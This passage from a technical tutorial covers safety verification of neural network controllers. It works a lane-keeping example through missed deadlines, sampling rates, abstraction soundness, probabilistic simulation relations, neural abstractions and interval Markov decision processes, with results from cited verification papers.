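On the physical arm, CauSyncVLA is more than five times faster than π0.5, but its response time varies more. Its 95th percentile is 25.5 milliseconds, almost twice its median, whereas that of π0.5 is less than 2 per cent above its median. CauSyncVLA makes about 22 plans a second, so roughly one plan a second takes longer than 25.5 milliseconds, and the percentile doesn't limit how much longer. The fast part also doesn't wait for a new image, so some of the information behind each command is older than the response time suggests.

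### Three models of timing

A proof needs a precise assumption about timing. The weakest assumption is a range, such as a gap of at most T seconds between consecutive updates. The timing is then nondeterministic, like a disturbance with |w| ≤ 0.1, and a verifier has to cover every sequence of gaps within the range.

Bounded patterns describe which deadlines the controller can miss. Xu and colleagues use two kinds, known as weakly hard constraints. One allows at most m misses in a row, and the other requires at least m hits among any k consecutive steps. Both can be written as a finite automaton, a set of locations connected by arrows labelled "hit" and "miss". For at most two misses in a row, the automaton has locations 0, 1 and 2, numbered by the misses since the last hit. A hit leads from any location to 0. A miss leads from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, but location 2 has no outgoing arrow for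 a miss. Every permitted sequence of hits and misses is a path through the automaton.

The strongest statement about timing is a probability law, for example that each step misses its deadline with probability 0.1, independently of the other steps. Only this model gives a probability of failure from timing alone. It also needs the most evidence, because it must correctly describe both how often misses occur and how they cluster.

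A scheduler, the program that decides which task runs when, can enforce a bounded pattern. Xu and colleagues worked out which patterns are safe for each controller, then combined the automata to find a schedule that keeps every controller within its safe patterns. They found safe schedules even for sets of controllers that together needed more processor time than was available.

### What happens after a missed deadline

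When a command is late, the controller can hold the previous one or set the command to zero. Suppose the lane-keeping vehicle starts at x = 0.5, there is no noise, and the first step is on time. The command is −0.5 and the vehicle moves to 0.1. If the controller then misses every deadline and holds its command, the positions are

- 1.2 × 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.38 after the first miss,
- 1.2 × (−0.38) − 0.5 = −0.956 after the second,
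- 1.2 × (−0.956) − 0.5 ≈ −1.65 after the third, which is outside the lane.

The held command was right for a vehicle at 0.5. Once the vehicle has crossed the centre, the same command pushes it towards the other edge. With a zero command, the vehicle drifts slowly outwards, from 0.1 to 0.173 after three misses.

The next table adds the Gaussian disturbance. Its last two columns give the probability that the vehicle is outside the lane at that step, assuming the loop had run on time long enough to settle before the misses began.

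| Misses in a row | Position, command held | Position, command zero | Risk, command held | Risk, command zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | −0.38 | 0.12 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| 2 | −0.956 | 0.144 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −1.65 | 0.173 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

A single miss with a held command raises the risk about fiftyfold. Zeroing the command is better here, but not always. If the road slopes and pushes the vehicle by 0.1 at every step, the loop settles at 0.125 with a steady command of −0.125. Holding this command keeps the vehicle where it is, whereas zeroing it lets the vehicle drift out of the lane at the fifth miss. Xu and colleagues compared the options on four linear control systems and found holding better on most of them.

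The scheduler must also decide how to handle a job, or computation, that overruns. It can kill the job and start a new one from a fresh sample, or let it finish and skip the next one. In the example, suppose that the job that starts at x = 0.1 overruns by one step, during which the vehicle moves to −0.38. If the scheduler kills the job, the next one starts from −0.38 and brings the vehicle to −0.076. If the job finishes instead, its command of −0.1, computed for a vehicle at 0.1, moves the vehicle from −0.38 to −0.556. Skipping the next job never gave the smallest deviation in the tests by Xu and colleagues. But if every job needs slightly more than a period, a scheduler that kills late jobs prevents the controller from ever producing a new command.

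### The state has to include the held command

When deadlines can be missed, the loop is no longer a Markov process in x, because the next state also depends on the held command. After a miss, a vehicle at 0.1 goes to −0.38 if the held command is −0.5, but to 0.02 if the held command is −0.1.

The remedy is to extend the state, as for a gust that lasts several steps. Let h be the command in force. When the controller holds its command after a miss, the loop without noise becomes

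- after a hit: x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + N(x(k)) and h(k+1) = N(x(k)),
- after a miss: x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + h(k) and h(k+1) = h(k).

The state must also include the scheduler's location in the automaton, which determines whether another miss is possible. If late jobs can finish, it must also include the old sample that the late job is still using. The extended loop is again a Markov process, so the same methods apply, but they require more computation. A grid with 100 cells for x and 100 for h has 10,000 cells, and two scheduler locations double that.

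For the lane-keeping loop with |w| ≤ 0.1, the worst case can still be worked out by hand. If s is the position at the last on-time sample and the controller holds the command −s, the position n steps later is (5 − 4 × 1.2ⁿ)s plus the effect of the disturbances. One miss means n = 2, which gives a factor of −0.76. If the vehicle was at the edge of the lane at the last on-time sample, its position after those two steps is at most 0.76 + 1.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.98 in magnitude. The vehicle therefore stays in its lane forever from any safe start, provided there is at most one miss in a row.

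Two misses in a row give n = 3 and a factor of −1.912, so each such burst reverses the offset's sign and almost doubles its size. A vehicle that starts at 0 can be out of its lane after two bursts, or six steps. The guaranteed range from 0 is 0.125 if the controller never misses and 0.917 if it never misses twice in a row.

For larger systems, Xu and colleagues bound how far the plant can deviate from the path it would follow without misses. Their simplest method ignores the automaton and allows a hit or a miss at every step. This is sound but useless when endless misses would make the plant diverge. It gave a finite bound for only one of the four systems, under one of the miss policies. A second method keeps a separate set of states for each location of the automaton. The third follows every permitted pattern exactly for a few steps, encloses the results separately for each location, and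 repeats. It gave a finite bound wherever it finished within an hour, but the number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of steps it follows. Where full coverage takes too long, they apply a Bayesian test to sampled patterns.

One of the test cases is a model racing car that updates its steering every 20 milliseconds and has a deviation limit of 0.01. The scheduler kills late jobs and sets the command to zero. If the controller misses at most one deadline in a row, the bound on the deviation is 0.0070, so the car is safe. If it can miss two in a row, the bound is 0.0169. The car is stable in both cases (it eventually returns to its path), so a stability proof would not have revealed the difference. The bound is conservative, so exceeding the limit doesn't prove that the car is unsafe. All the controllers in these tests are linear. A neural controller would add the approximation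 errors described in the previous section each time a job meets its deadline.

### Misses that come in bursts

The average rate of missed deadlines is a poor guide to risk because the risk depends on how many misses occur in a row. Suppose the controller misses 10 per cent of its deadlines. If the misses are independent, the probability that three in a row start at a given step is 0.1³ = 0.001. Now suppose each miss is followed by another with probability 0.8, perhaps because a competing task occupies the processor for several periods. To keep the overall rate at 10 per cent, a met deadline must be followed by a miss with probability 0.022. The probability of three misses in a row is then 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064, which is 64 times as high.

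In the second case, bursts of misses are rarer, about two per 100 steps instead of nine, but they last five steps on average rather than 1.1. The probability of three consecutive misses within 100 steps therefore rises from about 8 per cent to 76 per cent.

A verifier can handle this law by adding a state variable that records whether the last step was a hit or a miss. Estimating the law is harder because it requires information about bursts, which an unordered log of latencies or a percentile, such as those for CauSyncVLA, does not contain. If the data give only an upper limit on the probability that one miss follows another, a cautious analysis treats that probability as nondeterministic up to the limit.

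### Why faster control can be harder to verify

A shorter sampling period reduces the duration of each deadline miss and usually improves control, but it can make a proof harder.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) studies an aircraft that taxies at 5 metres per second. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error from images, which come from an image generator instead of a camera. A simple formula converts these estimates into a steering angle. The analysis divides the states into 128 × 128 cells and computes, for each cell, which cells the aircraft might occupy one control period later. It then works backwards from the edge of the runway, marks every cell from which some path leads off the runway, and counts the remaining cells as verified.

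The method verified 90 per cent of the cells at 1 hertz (one command a second), 89 per cent at 2 hertz, 76 per cent at 10 hertz and none at 100 hertz. The decline comes from rounding in the analysis, not from the aircraft becoming more dangerous when its controller reacts faster. At the end of every period, the analysis replaces the reachable set with all the cells it touches, and at 100 hertz it does this a hundred times a second.

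Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, found the same effect in the camera-based braking loop on which Akinwande and colleagues later tested CLIPPER. The analysis uses cells 0.6 metres long and 0.3 metres per second wide, and the controller runs at 20 hertz. A car in the slowest and most distant cell moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one period, but this can take it into the next cell. The analysis must then assume that the car could be anywhere in that cell, including at the far border, which it can cross in the next period. The computed set therefore advances by 0.6 metres per period, or 12 metres per second, and eventually reaches the obstacle, although the car is barely moving.

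Cai and colleagues reduce such errors with two ideas from the previous section. Composition bounds the plant and the network together, and unrolling links several control periods so that rounding errors don't build up between them. For the taxiing aircraft, the set of cells in which it finally settles shrank from 661 with the older method to 383 with composition and 240 with two unrolled steps. Computing time rose from 51 hours for one step to 3955 hours for two.

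For the braking loop, the next table shows how many of the 10,000 cells were verified with one, two and three unrolled steps.

| Control frequency | Unsafe in simulation | Verified, 1 step | Verified, 2 steps | Verified, 3 steps | Undecided after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hertz | 3463 | 0 | 384 | 2669 | 3868 |
| 10 hertz | 3521 | 390 | 2892 | 5739 | 740 |
| 5 hertz | 3617 | 2859 | 5883 | 6035 | 348 |

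Slower control makes the car slightly more dangerous but much easier to verify. The car has 4.4 per cent more unsafe cells at 5 hertz than at 20. The trend is the same as for the aircraft. In a table in the paper's appendix, the labels for 5 and 20 hertz appear to be swapped, because the row marked 5 hertz contains the counts that the main text gives for 20. The table therefore seems to show the opposite trend, with the fewest verified cells at 5 hertz.

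ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by assuming the controller acts continuously. In each cell, they replace the network with a linear function of the state plus an error band. The plant and controller then form a single differential equation, which the tool CORA can follow over a longer time step, so the rounding is no longer needed at every command. They verified 84 per cent of the cells this way.

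That figure is not yet proven, because the error bands come from sampled outputs of the network and a verifier must still confirm that the true output never leaves them. Two leading tools, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, could not determine this for about 80 per cent of the cells, even though α,β-CROWN had up to 12 hours per query. In most of the remaining cells the output stayed within the band, but in a few it left the band by about 5 per cent. After ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues widened all the bands by 10 per cent, the verified share was 83 per cent, but most of the bands remained unconfirmed.

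Continuous actuation is also an idealisation, since a digital controller always has a nonzero period. None of these results covers jitter, because each analysis fixes the frequency in advance. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues leave varying frequencies to future work.

### Proofs that allow any gap up to a limit

Differential dynamic logic can cover irregular timing directly. It is a logic for programs that mix discrete steps, such as a controller's decision, with continuous motion. In a typical model, the controller chooses a command, a clock starts at zero, and the plant moves for any length of time up to T. This cycle repeats any number of times. Because the model doesn't fix the time between decisions, a proof covers every sequence of intervals no longer than T.

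Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, connect such models to neural networks. Their method needs a control envelope, a rule specifying which commands are permitted in each state, and a proof that the plant stays safe under every controller that follows the rule. It also needs an invariant, a set of states that the plant never leaves under the rule. A network verifier then checks that the network follows the rule in every state of the invariant. This check is open-loop, but the property being checked already accounts for the plant and the timing.

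In the lane-keeping loop without noise, the invariant is the lane itself. Measuring time in sampling periods, the envelope permits a command u in state x if

|1.2ᵗx + 5(1.2ᵗ − 1)u| ≤ 1 for every t from 0 to T.

The expression inside the bars is the position after time t if the controller holds u. A vehicle in its lane at one update therefore stays there until the next, and so on forever. For the network's command, u = −x, the expression becomes (5 − 4 × 1.2ᵗ)x, which stays within the lane from every safe state as long as T, the longest gap between updates, is at most 2.22 periods. One missed deadline makes a gap of two periods, which is within this limit, and two in a row make a gap of three, which exceeds it. This agrees with the analysis of missed deadlines. The weakened network, with u = −0.1x, fails the check for every positive T.

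Teuber and colleagues applied the method to eight networks, each with 270 ReLU units, for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft. For an intruder in level flight, they proved two networks safe, in about 20 minutes each, and found the other six unsafe. In one case, the network advises a climb and then reverses to a descent, and six seconds later the aircraft nearly collide. The proofs leave out the advisory "clear of conflict".

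Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, model a car on a single lane with another car ahead or behind. The controlled car reacts at least once every T seconds, but not necessarily at regular intervals, while the other car can change its acceleration at any time. The braking force can also vary between known limits. They prove that the control envelope is safe however long the trip lasts, but both trained networks they checked violated it in some states. They trace part of the problem to differences between the specification and the simulator used to train the networks.

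These guarantees hold for all time because the models contain no unbounded noise and no probabilities. In both models, the controller reads the state and sets the command at the same instant, so the models cover irregular gaps between decisions but not the latency of each decision. To cover latency, a model would also need a variable for the command still in force.

### Delays of any length and samples on demand

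*Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (Montazeri and Siami, 2025) proves stability for constant delays of any length, using a test that took about 50 microseconds on the paper's example. The proof assumes that the plant is linear and noise-free, and that the network outputs zero when its input is zero. Within a region around that point, the network's output must lie between two known multiples of its input. The main restriction is that the loop must be positive, meaning that states that start at or above zero never fall below it. Under these conditions, states that start near zero and have no negative values in their recent history shrink towards zero exponentially.

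No stability guarantee can hold for delays of any length in the lane-keeping loop, because its plant is unstable without control. With a long enough delay, the vehicle leaves the lane before the first correction arrives. Montazeri and Siami's example is also unstable without control, but only because of a delayed term in the plant. The network's command arrives with the same delay and cancels most of that term. Their theorem doesn't cover delays that change from step to step, and it proves stability but doesn't give a bound on reaching unsafe states.

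Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, use irregular sampling to save communication. In one scheme, a trigger checks the state at regular intervals and sends it to the network only when it has moved far enough from the last value sent. In the other, the controller calculates when it will need the next sample. Between samples, the controller holds its command. The plant is linear except for an uncertain part whose effect has a known bound, and the sensors measure the full state. The method computes an ellipsoid of starting states from which the loop converges to its target.

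Here the gaps are irregular because the trigger sets them, and it allows a long gap only in states where one is acceptable. Delays from a busy processor do not depend on the state, so a new command may be late just when the trigger requires one.

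## When a proof about an abstract model holds for the concrete system

Every proof in the preceding sections is about a simplified model of the control loop. These models replace reachable sets with boxes, ReLU units with straight lines, individual states with cells, and Gaussian noise with truncated noise. The simplified model is called the abstraction, and the loop the engineer wants a guarantee about is the concrete system. A proof about the abstraction holds for the concrete system only under certain conditions. If one of them fails, the concrete system can be unsafe even though the proof that the abstraction is safe is correct.

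### The transfer argument

The argument that carries a proof over has three premises:

1. Every behaviour of the concrete system has a matching behaviour in the abstraction.
2. Every abstract state that matches an unsafe concrete state counts as unsafe.
3. No behaviour of the abstraction reaches an unsafe abstract state.

The concrete system is therefore safe. If one of its behaviours reached an unsafe state, there would be a matching abstract behaviour by premise 1, and it would be unsafe by premise 2, which contradicts premise 3. A verification tool normally checks premise 3. Premises 1 and 2 depend on how the abstraction was built, and analysing the abstraction alone cannot reveal that they fail.

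For the lane-keeping loop with |w| ≤ 0.1, the abstraction can be a small graph. Its states are four cells, A = [−1, −0.5), B = [−0.5, 0), C = [0, 0.5) and D = [0.5, 1], plus one unsafe state for everything outside the lane. An arrow leads from one cell to another if some vehicle in the first can be in the second one step later:

- From D, the next position 0.2x + w lies in [0, 0.3], so the only arrow leads to C.
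- From C, it lies in [−0.1, 0.2), so arrows lead to B and C.
- From B, it lies in [−0.2, 0.1), so arrows again lead to B and C.
- From A, it lies in [−0.3, 0), so the only arrow leads to B.

No arrow leads out of the lane. The graph is therefore safe forever, and so is the vehicle at every sample.

### Simulation relations

A simulation relation reduces premise 1 to a check of single steps. It is a set of pairs, each made of a concrete state x and an abstract partner s, with two properties:

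- Every initial concrete state has an initial abstract state as a partner.
- If x and s are partners and x can move to x′, then s can move to some partner s′ of x′.

Applying the second property repeatedly matches each state of a concrete trajectory, however long, to an abstract state. In the graph above, each position's match is the cell that contains it. The abstraction includes every move the vehicle can make and may include others.

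*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) uses a definition of this kind for systems with unknown dynamics. A neural network compresses each concrete state x, and the partner of x is the region that contains the compressed state. Every concrete trajectory must have an abstract trajectory that visits the partner of each concrete state at the same step, but the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

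### Matching probabilities with a coupling

If the property is a bound on a probability, the abstraction needs the right probabilities as well as the right possible moves. Under Gaussian noise, a vehicle can go from any cell to any other in one step, so a graph with every possible arrow satisfies premise 1 but can't be used to prove the bound.

A coupling compares the probabilities of two models by drawing both next states jointly, so that each state on its own follows its model's distribution. The two distributions match if some coupling always produces partners. Badings and Abate (2025) give a small example in *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems*. Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, let y be uniform between 0 and 1, and call them partners if y = |x|. The coupling draws x from its distribution and sets y to |x|, which makes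 y uniform between 0 and 1 and ensures that the two are always partners.

The same idea halves the state space of the lane-keeping loop. Because the Gaussian disturbance is symmetric, an abstraction needs to track only the distance from the centre, y = |x|, with next value |0.2y + w|. The coupling gives both models the same disturbance when the vehicle is right of centre and opposite disturbances when it is left of centre. The distances then always agree, so both models have the same survival probability over 100 steps, 0.897. On a road that slopes to one side, the disturbance is not symmetric and the relation fails.

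A probabilistic simulation relation requires such a coupling for the initial states and for every pair of related states. When a model also contains nondeterminism, Badings and Abate require that for every choice an adversary can make in the concrete system, some choice in the abstraction gives a matching distribution. The worst-case probability of success in the concrete system is then at least the worst-case probability in the abstraction. If the controller is still to be designed, their full definition also requires every abstract control input to have a concrete counterpart, but this requirement does not apply to a fixed neural controller.

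### Approximate relations and how their errors add up

An abstract model rarely matches the concrete system exactly when its cells group many states together. In the lane-keeping loop, the probability of leaving the lane in the next step is 0.00086 from the centre and 0.0039 from the edge, so no single probability is correct for the whole lane.

If an engineer treats the lane as the single point 0, the abstract vehicle starts each step from the centre, so its next position is w. Its probability of surviving 100 steps is 0.99914¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.918, which is higher than the real vehicle's 0.897. A survival probability of at least 0.91 could therefore be proved for the model even though it doesn't hold for the real vehicle.

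An approximate relation can repair the proof by measuring how far the two models differ. Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2016), in *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations*, allow two errors, which they call ε and δ. To avoid a clash with earlier symbols, they are η and θ here:

- The state error η is the largest distance between the outputs of two partners, such as their positions.
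- The probability error θ is the largest chance that the coupled next states are not partners. *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems* (2018) describes it as the share of probability that no coupling can bring into the relation.

For N steps, the two models must be partners at the start and after each step. This happens with probability at least (1 − θ)ᴺ⁺¹. Haesaert and colleagues therefore prove that

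P(concrete system safe) ≥ P(abstraction safe with a margin of η) − [1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ⁺¹].

If both models start in the same state, the exponent can be N instead of N + 1.

For the single-point model, if the same disturbance acts on the real and abstract vehicles, their positions differ by 0.2x, which is at most 0.2 while the real vehicle is in its lane. So η = 0.2 and θ = 0, and the abstract vehicle has to stay within 0.8 of the centre. It does so for 100 steps with probability 0.46, which is a sound but poor lower bound on the probability that the real vehicle stays in its lane.

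Requiring the positions to agree exactly would be far worse. From the edge of the lane, the two Gaussian distributions have means 0.2 and 0, and even under the best coupling the next positions differ with probability 0.26. This probability error accumulates with every step, so the permitted error over 100 steps would be almost 1. The state error in this example stays at 0.2 because the controller keeps shrinking old differences.

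Even when θ is small, the error accumulates over time. If θ is 0.001, the error is 0.096 over 100 steps and 0.63 over 1000. Keeping the error below 0.01 requires a θ of about 0.0001 for 100 steps, and about 0.0000003 for an hour at ten steps a second.

Cutting off the Gaussian noise at 0.8, as in the section on reachable sets, is an approximation with η = 0 and θ = 0.0077, which explains why the failure bound there was 0.54. When one approximation follows another, their errors add. Dropping the remaining noise as well gives a state error of 0.8/(1 − 0.2) = 1, which equals the distance from the centre to the edge. This agrees with the earlier finding that 0.8 is the largest usable cutoff.

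Haesaert and colleagues apply the method to heating in a two-zone building. Their abstraction drops the noise and the outside temperature, with η = 0.16 degrees and θ = 0.073. The target range of 20.5 to 21 degrees therefore shrinks to between 20.66 and 20.84 in the abstraction. In a simulated run of 200 steps, the difference exceeded 0.16 degrees four times, while the theory allows about 15. But the guaranteed probability of staying within 0.16 degrees for all 200 steps is less than one in a million. The controller restarts the abstraction from a matching state whenever the difference exceeds this bound, which works in the simulation but does not restore the guarantee for the whole run.

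Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes two ways to account for an abstraction's error. An engineer can tighten the property, as with the margin η, or add the error to the model as nondeterminism. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) favours adding nondeterminism for long horizons, where accumulated errors make a bound too conservative. When the lane is a single cell, this means giving the cell the highest risk of any state in it, 0.0039 per step. This gives a sound survival bound of 0.68, much better than 0.46. The next section develops this approach with many cells.

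### Covering every state and every moment

The false bound of 0.918 came from checking only the centre of a cell and assuming that the rest of the cell behaves the same way. Smaller cells reduce this error but don't remove it, and testing more points doesn't remove it either. The sampled error bands in the study of a taxiing aircraft could be wrong for the same reason wherever no verifier has confirmed them.

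A cell that contains even one unsafe state must also be labeled unsafe. In Badings (2025), *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*, one example divides the line from −1 to 1 into cells of width 0.5 and labels only the cell from 0.5 to 1 unsafe. If the states from 0.4 to 1.1 are actually unsafe, the labels miss 0.45 and 1.05, so a trajectory can end in an unsafe state while the corresponding abstract trajectory ends in a safe one. The resulting error can be large. Suppose a barrier narrows the lane to |x| ≤ 0.9, but the outermost cells still extend to 1 and count as safe. The analysis then gives a survival probability of 0.90 when the true value is about 0.72.

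A plant also moves between samples. Suppose there is a pothole from 0.4 to 0.6 and the vehicle starts at 0.9, with noise |w| ≤ 0.1. One step later the vehicle is between 0.08 and 0.28, and after that it stays within 0.16 of the centre. No sample falls in the pothole, so a proof about a model with only sampled positions can show that the vehicle avoids it. But the vehicle has to cross the pothole to get from 0.9 to 0.28 or below. Without noise, it is in the pothole from 44 to 71 per cent of the way through the first period. A sound analysis encloses all the positions the vehicle can take during each period.

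A local approximation can become inaccurate partway through a time step. For small angles, the sine of a car's heading is nearly the heading itself, and for headings up to 0.1 radians the error is less than 0.0002. If the car turns from 0.05 to 0.5 radians within one step, the error reaches 0.02, more than a hundred times the bound. The bound therefore applies throughout a step only if the heading stays within 0.1 radians for the whole step. Checking the heading at the start and end is not enough, because the car may leave that range and return in between.

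To rule this out, a tool can first compute the reachable set for the whole step as if the approximation held everywhere, then check that this set lies strictly inside the region. This reasoning is not circular, because the approximation is valid until a trajectory leaves the region. Up to that point, the computed set contains the trajectory, so the trajectory cannot reach the boundary.

The lane-keeping network is another example. The formula u = −x holds only in the lane, because the command stays at ±1 further out. A vehicle at 6 therefore moves to 1.2 × 6 − 1 = 6.2 and keeps drifting away, yet from the formula alone one could "prove" that it returns to the lane from anywhere.

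### Unknown choices and hidden memory

When the probabilities of a choice are unknown, treating all options as equally likely may give a wrong result. Suppose the road in the lane-keeping example adds a push of either 0.1 or −0.1 to the Gaussian disturbance. The table gives the probability of surviving 100 steps under different assumptions about this push.

| Assumption about the push | Survival probability |
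|---|---|
| A coin toss decides its direction at every step | 0.83 |
| It has the same unknown direction throughout | 0.80 |
| An adversary picks the direction at every step | 0.77 |

If the road slopes steadily to one side, a guarantee of 0.83 is false. The guarantee of 0.77, which assumes an adversary, holds for every case in the table, but it is pessimistic for a steady slope because such a slope doesn't change direction whenever the vehicle crosses the centre. Badings and Abate point out the same conservatism for parameters that are fixed but unknown. Requiring the adversary to keep to one value would remove this conservatism, but the resulting model is partially observable and much harder to solve.

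The model's state must contain everything the future depends on, such as a held command or a lasting gust. In an office model by Haesaert and colleagues, the outside temperature differs from the weather forecast by a random amount that changes slowly. Each deviation is 0.7788 times the one five minutes earlier plus fresh noise, so they include it as a fifth state variable.

Leaving such a variable out can badly understate the risk. Suppose the gusts in the lane-keeping loop still have a standard deviation of 0.3, but each depends on the previous one as strongly as in that weather model. The long-run probability of being outside the lane at a given step is then about 0.005. A model with independent gusts gives 0.001, even though it has the correct distribution for each gust.

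### Neural abstractions

Neural networks can also help to build an abstraction. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2022), in *Neural Abstractions*, replace the equations of a nonlinear plant with a network and a proven bound on the error. Suppose the state changes at a rate f(x) + d, where the disturbance d has size at most b. If a network N satisfies

|f(x) − N(x)| ≤ e for every x in a region X,

then the abstraction is a system that changes at rate N(x) + d′, where d′ can have any size up to b + e. Every trajectory of the plant in X is also a trajectory of this system, because its true rate differs from N(x) by at most e from the network's error and b from the disturbance. Safety of the abstraction therefore implies safety of the plant, as long as the plant stays in X.

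Air drag, which grows with the square of speed, shows how this simplifies a plant. With speed v scaled to run from 0 to 1, the network

N(v) = 0.5 ReLU(v) + ReLU(v − 0.5)

matches v² at 0, 0.5 and 1 and is never wrong by more than 0.0625. The curve has become two straight pieces. Four units give four pieces and cut the error to 0.0156.

Abate and colleagues find such networks with a loop of two programs:

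1. A learner trains the network on sample points of the plant's equations.
2. A certifier searches the whole region for a state where the error exceeds the bound. It is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula has a solution.
3. If the certifier finds such a state, the learner adds it and some nearby points to the samples and trains again. If the certifier proves that none exists, the abstraction is ready.

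The trained network is piecewise linear, so the abstraction is a collection of regions, each with linear dynamics. The tool SpaceEx then computes the abstraction's reachable sets. The next table compares this method with Flow*, an established tool that works directly on the nonlinear equations. Times are in seconds.

| Model | Flow* | Neural abstraction | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 1.3 | 215 | 8 |
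| Steam governor | 62 | 219 | 29 |
| Exponential | failed after 1034 | 308 | 12 |
| Water tank | failed | 49 | 6 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | failed | 19 | 12 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | failed | 59 | 32 |

Flow* is faster on the models where it works, but it relies on derivatives. In the last three models, the slope of the rate of change becomes infinite at some states, as the slope of a square root does at zero. The certifier needs only the size of the error, not derivatives of the plant.

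The method does not scale well. *Formal Verification of Dynamical Models via Neural Synthesis* (Edwards, 2024) extends it to a water-tank model with six state variables. Building the abstraction and computing one second of motion took 426 seconds on average, most of it in the certifier, and 1659 seconds in the slowest of ten runs.

Edwards also compares types of network. On the second non-Lipschitz model, networks with constant output in each region had an average error bound of 1.97 and took 33 seconds in total. Piecewise linear networks reduced the bound to 0.12 and took 86 seconds. Smooth networks reduced it to 0.08 but took 368 seconds, because the abstraction is itself nonlinear and needs Flow*. The best choice depends on how much error is acceptable in the safety proof.

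These abstractions assume bounded disturbances and no separate digital controller. In a stochastic loop, the network's error can be modeled as a nondeterministic term alongside the random one, and the analysis must then assume the error takes its worst value at every step.

### Spurious counterexamples and refinement

An abstract trajectory that reaches an unsafe state may be a spurious counterexample, which exists only because the abstraction adds behaviours. This happened in the braking study, where the slow car's computed position jumped a whole cell per period.

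The four-cell graph of the lane-keeping loop also produces a spurious counterexample if the requirement is stricter. Suppose the vehicle may start anywhere in the lane but must be within 0.35 of the centre at every later sample. Cell C contains positions up to 0.5, so it now counts as unsafe, and the arrow from D to C is a counterexample. Replaying it on the concrete loop shows that it is spurious, because a vehicle that starts in D is between 0 and 0.3 one step later.

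The replay also shows where to split B and C. Splitting B at −0.35 and C at 0.35 separates the positions the vehicle can reach from those it can't. After the split, the only arrow from D leads to the part of C next to the centre, and the only arrow from A leads to the corresponding part of B. From these inner parts, the vehicle's next position is always within 0.17 of the centre, so the refined graph is enough to prove the requirement.

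In counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a tool analyses a coarse abstraction and replays any counterexample on the concrete system. If the counterexample is real, the system is unsafe, but if it is spurious, the tool refines the abstraction where the replay failed and tries again. A single trajectory is rarely enough to decide whether a probabilistic property holds, so for these properties tools refine the cells that contribute most to the uncertainty in the probability bound.

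Refinement can also reduce an error bound without adding cells. A neural abstraction starts with one bound for the whole region X, although the network is more accurate in most places. Edwards uses the solver to check a smaller bound separately for each linear region. If a check fails, the original bound still holds there, so the attempt takes time but leaves the abstraction sound.

The certifier can produce spurious counterexamples of its own. The solver that Edwards uses finds every real violation of the error bound, but because it allows a small numerical tolerance, it may also report one that does not exist. The learner may then keep retraining a network that already meets the bound.

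Using finer cells quickly increases the amount of computation. Halving the width of every cell in each dimension doubles the number of cells once per state variable, so with four variables, 320,000 cells become 5.12 million.

### Soundness, completeness and conservatism

A sound method can fail to prove that a safe system is safe, whereas a complete method proves every safe system safe. Neural abstractions are sound but not complete. So are most methods for nonlinear loops, because the general problem is undecidable for such loops. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that always answers "not proved" never makes a false claim, as Badings observes of a related problem.

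A conservative method can fail to prove guarantees that are true, and this conservatism can grow abruptly as the system's parameters become less certain. Badings and Abate designed a controller for a simulated car that has to reach a goal and avoid obstacles. When the car's steering response and drag were known exactly, their abstraction guaranteed success with probability at least 0.996. When both parameters were known only to lie between 0.8 and 0.9, the guarantee was 0.995. When the range was 0.7 to 1.0, the abstraction allowed so many transitions that it gave no useful bound. This does not show that a car in that range is dangerous or that no controller would work for it.

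## Finite models with probability intervals

The previous section treated the whole lane as one cell and assigned it the risk of its riskiest state, which gave a sound but pessimistic survival bound of 0.68. An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) extends the idea to many cells. It is a finite model in which each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value.

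### From the loop to a table of intervals

An engineer builds an IMDP from a neural control loop in four steps:

1. Divide the safe set into cells. Each cell becomes a state of the model, and one more state stands for everything outside.
2. Bound the network's output on each cell, and from this the range of positions the loop can move to before noise is added.
3. For every pair of cells, bound the probability of moving from the first to the second in one step.
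4. Make the unsafe state absorbing, which means that the model never leaves it. A vehicle that leaves the lane and drifts back then still counts as a failure.

In step 3, the limits must hold for every state in the starting cell. Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, give the standard definition. With P for the transition kernel, the limits for moving from cell c to cell c′ are

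lower(c, c′) = min P(x, c′) and upper(c, c′) = max P(x, c′), over all states x in c.

A tool that can't find the exact minimum and maximum may use any lower limit below the minimum and any upper limit above the maximum. If the noise distribution is unknown, the tool can estimate the limits from samples, but they then hold only with a stated confidence.

Step 2 often decides whether the result is useful. With the whole lane as one cell, interval arithmetic allows positions as far out as 2.2 before noise, because it ignores the link between the state and the command. The upper bound on the probability of leaving the lane is then almost 1, which is too loose to prove anything useful. Linear bounds keep this link and put the position within 0.2 of the centre before noise. The probability of leaving the lane then ranges from 0.00086 at the centre to 0.00386 at a distance of 0.2.

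In this one-cell model, assuming the highest risk at every step gives a lower bound of 0.68 on the probability of surviving 100 steps, and assuming the lowest risk gives an upper bound of 0.92. The true probability, 0.897, is between the two.

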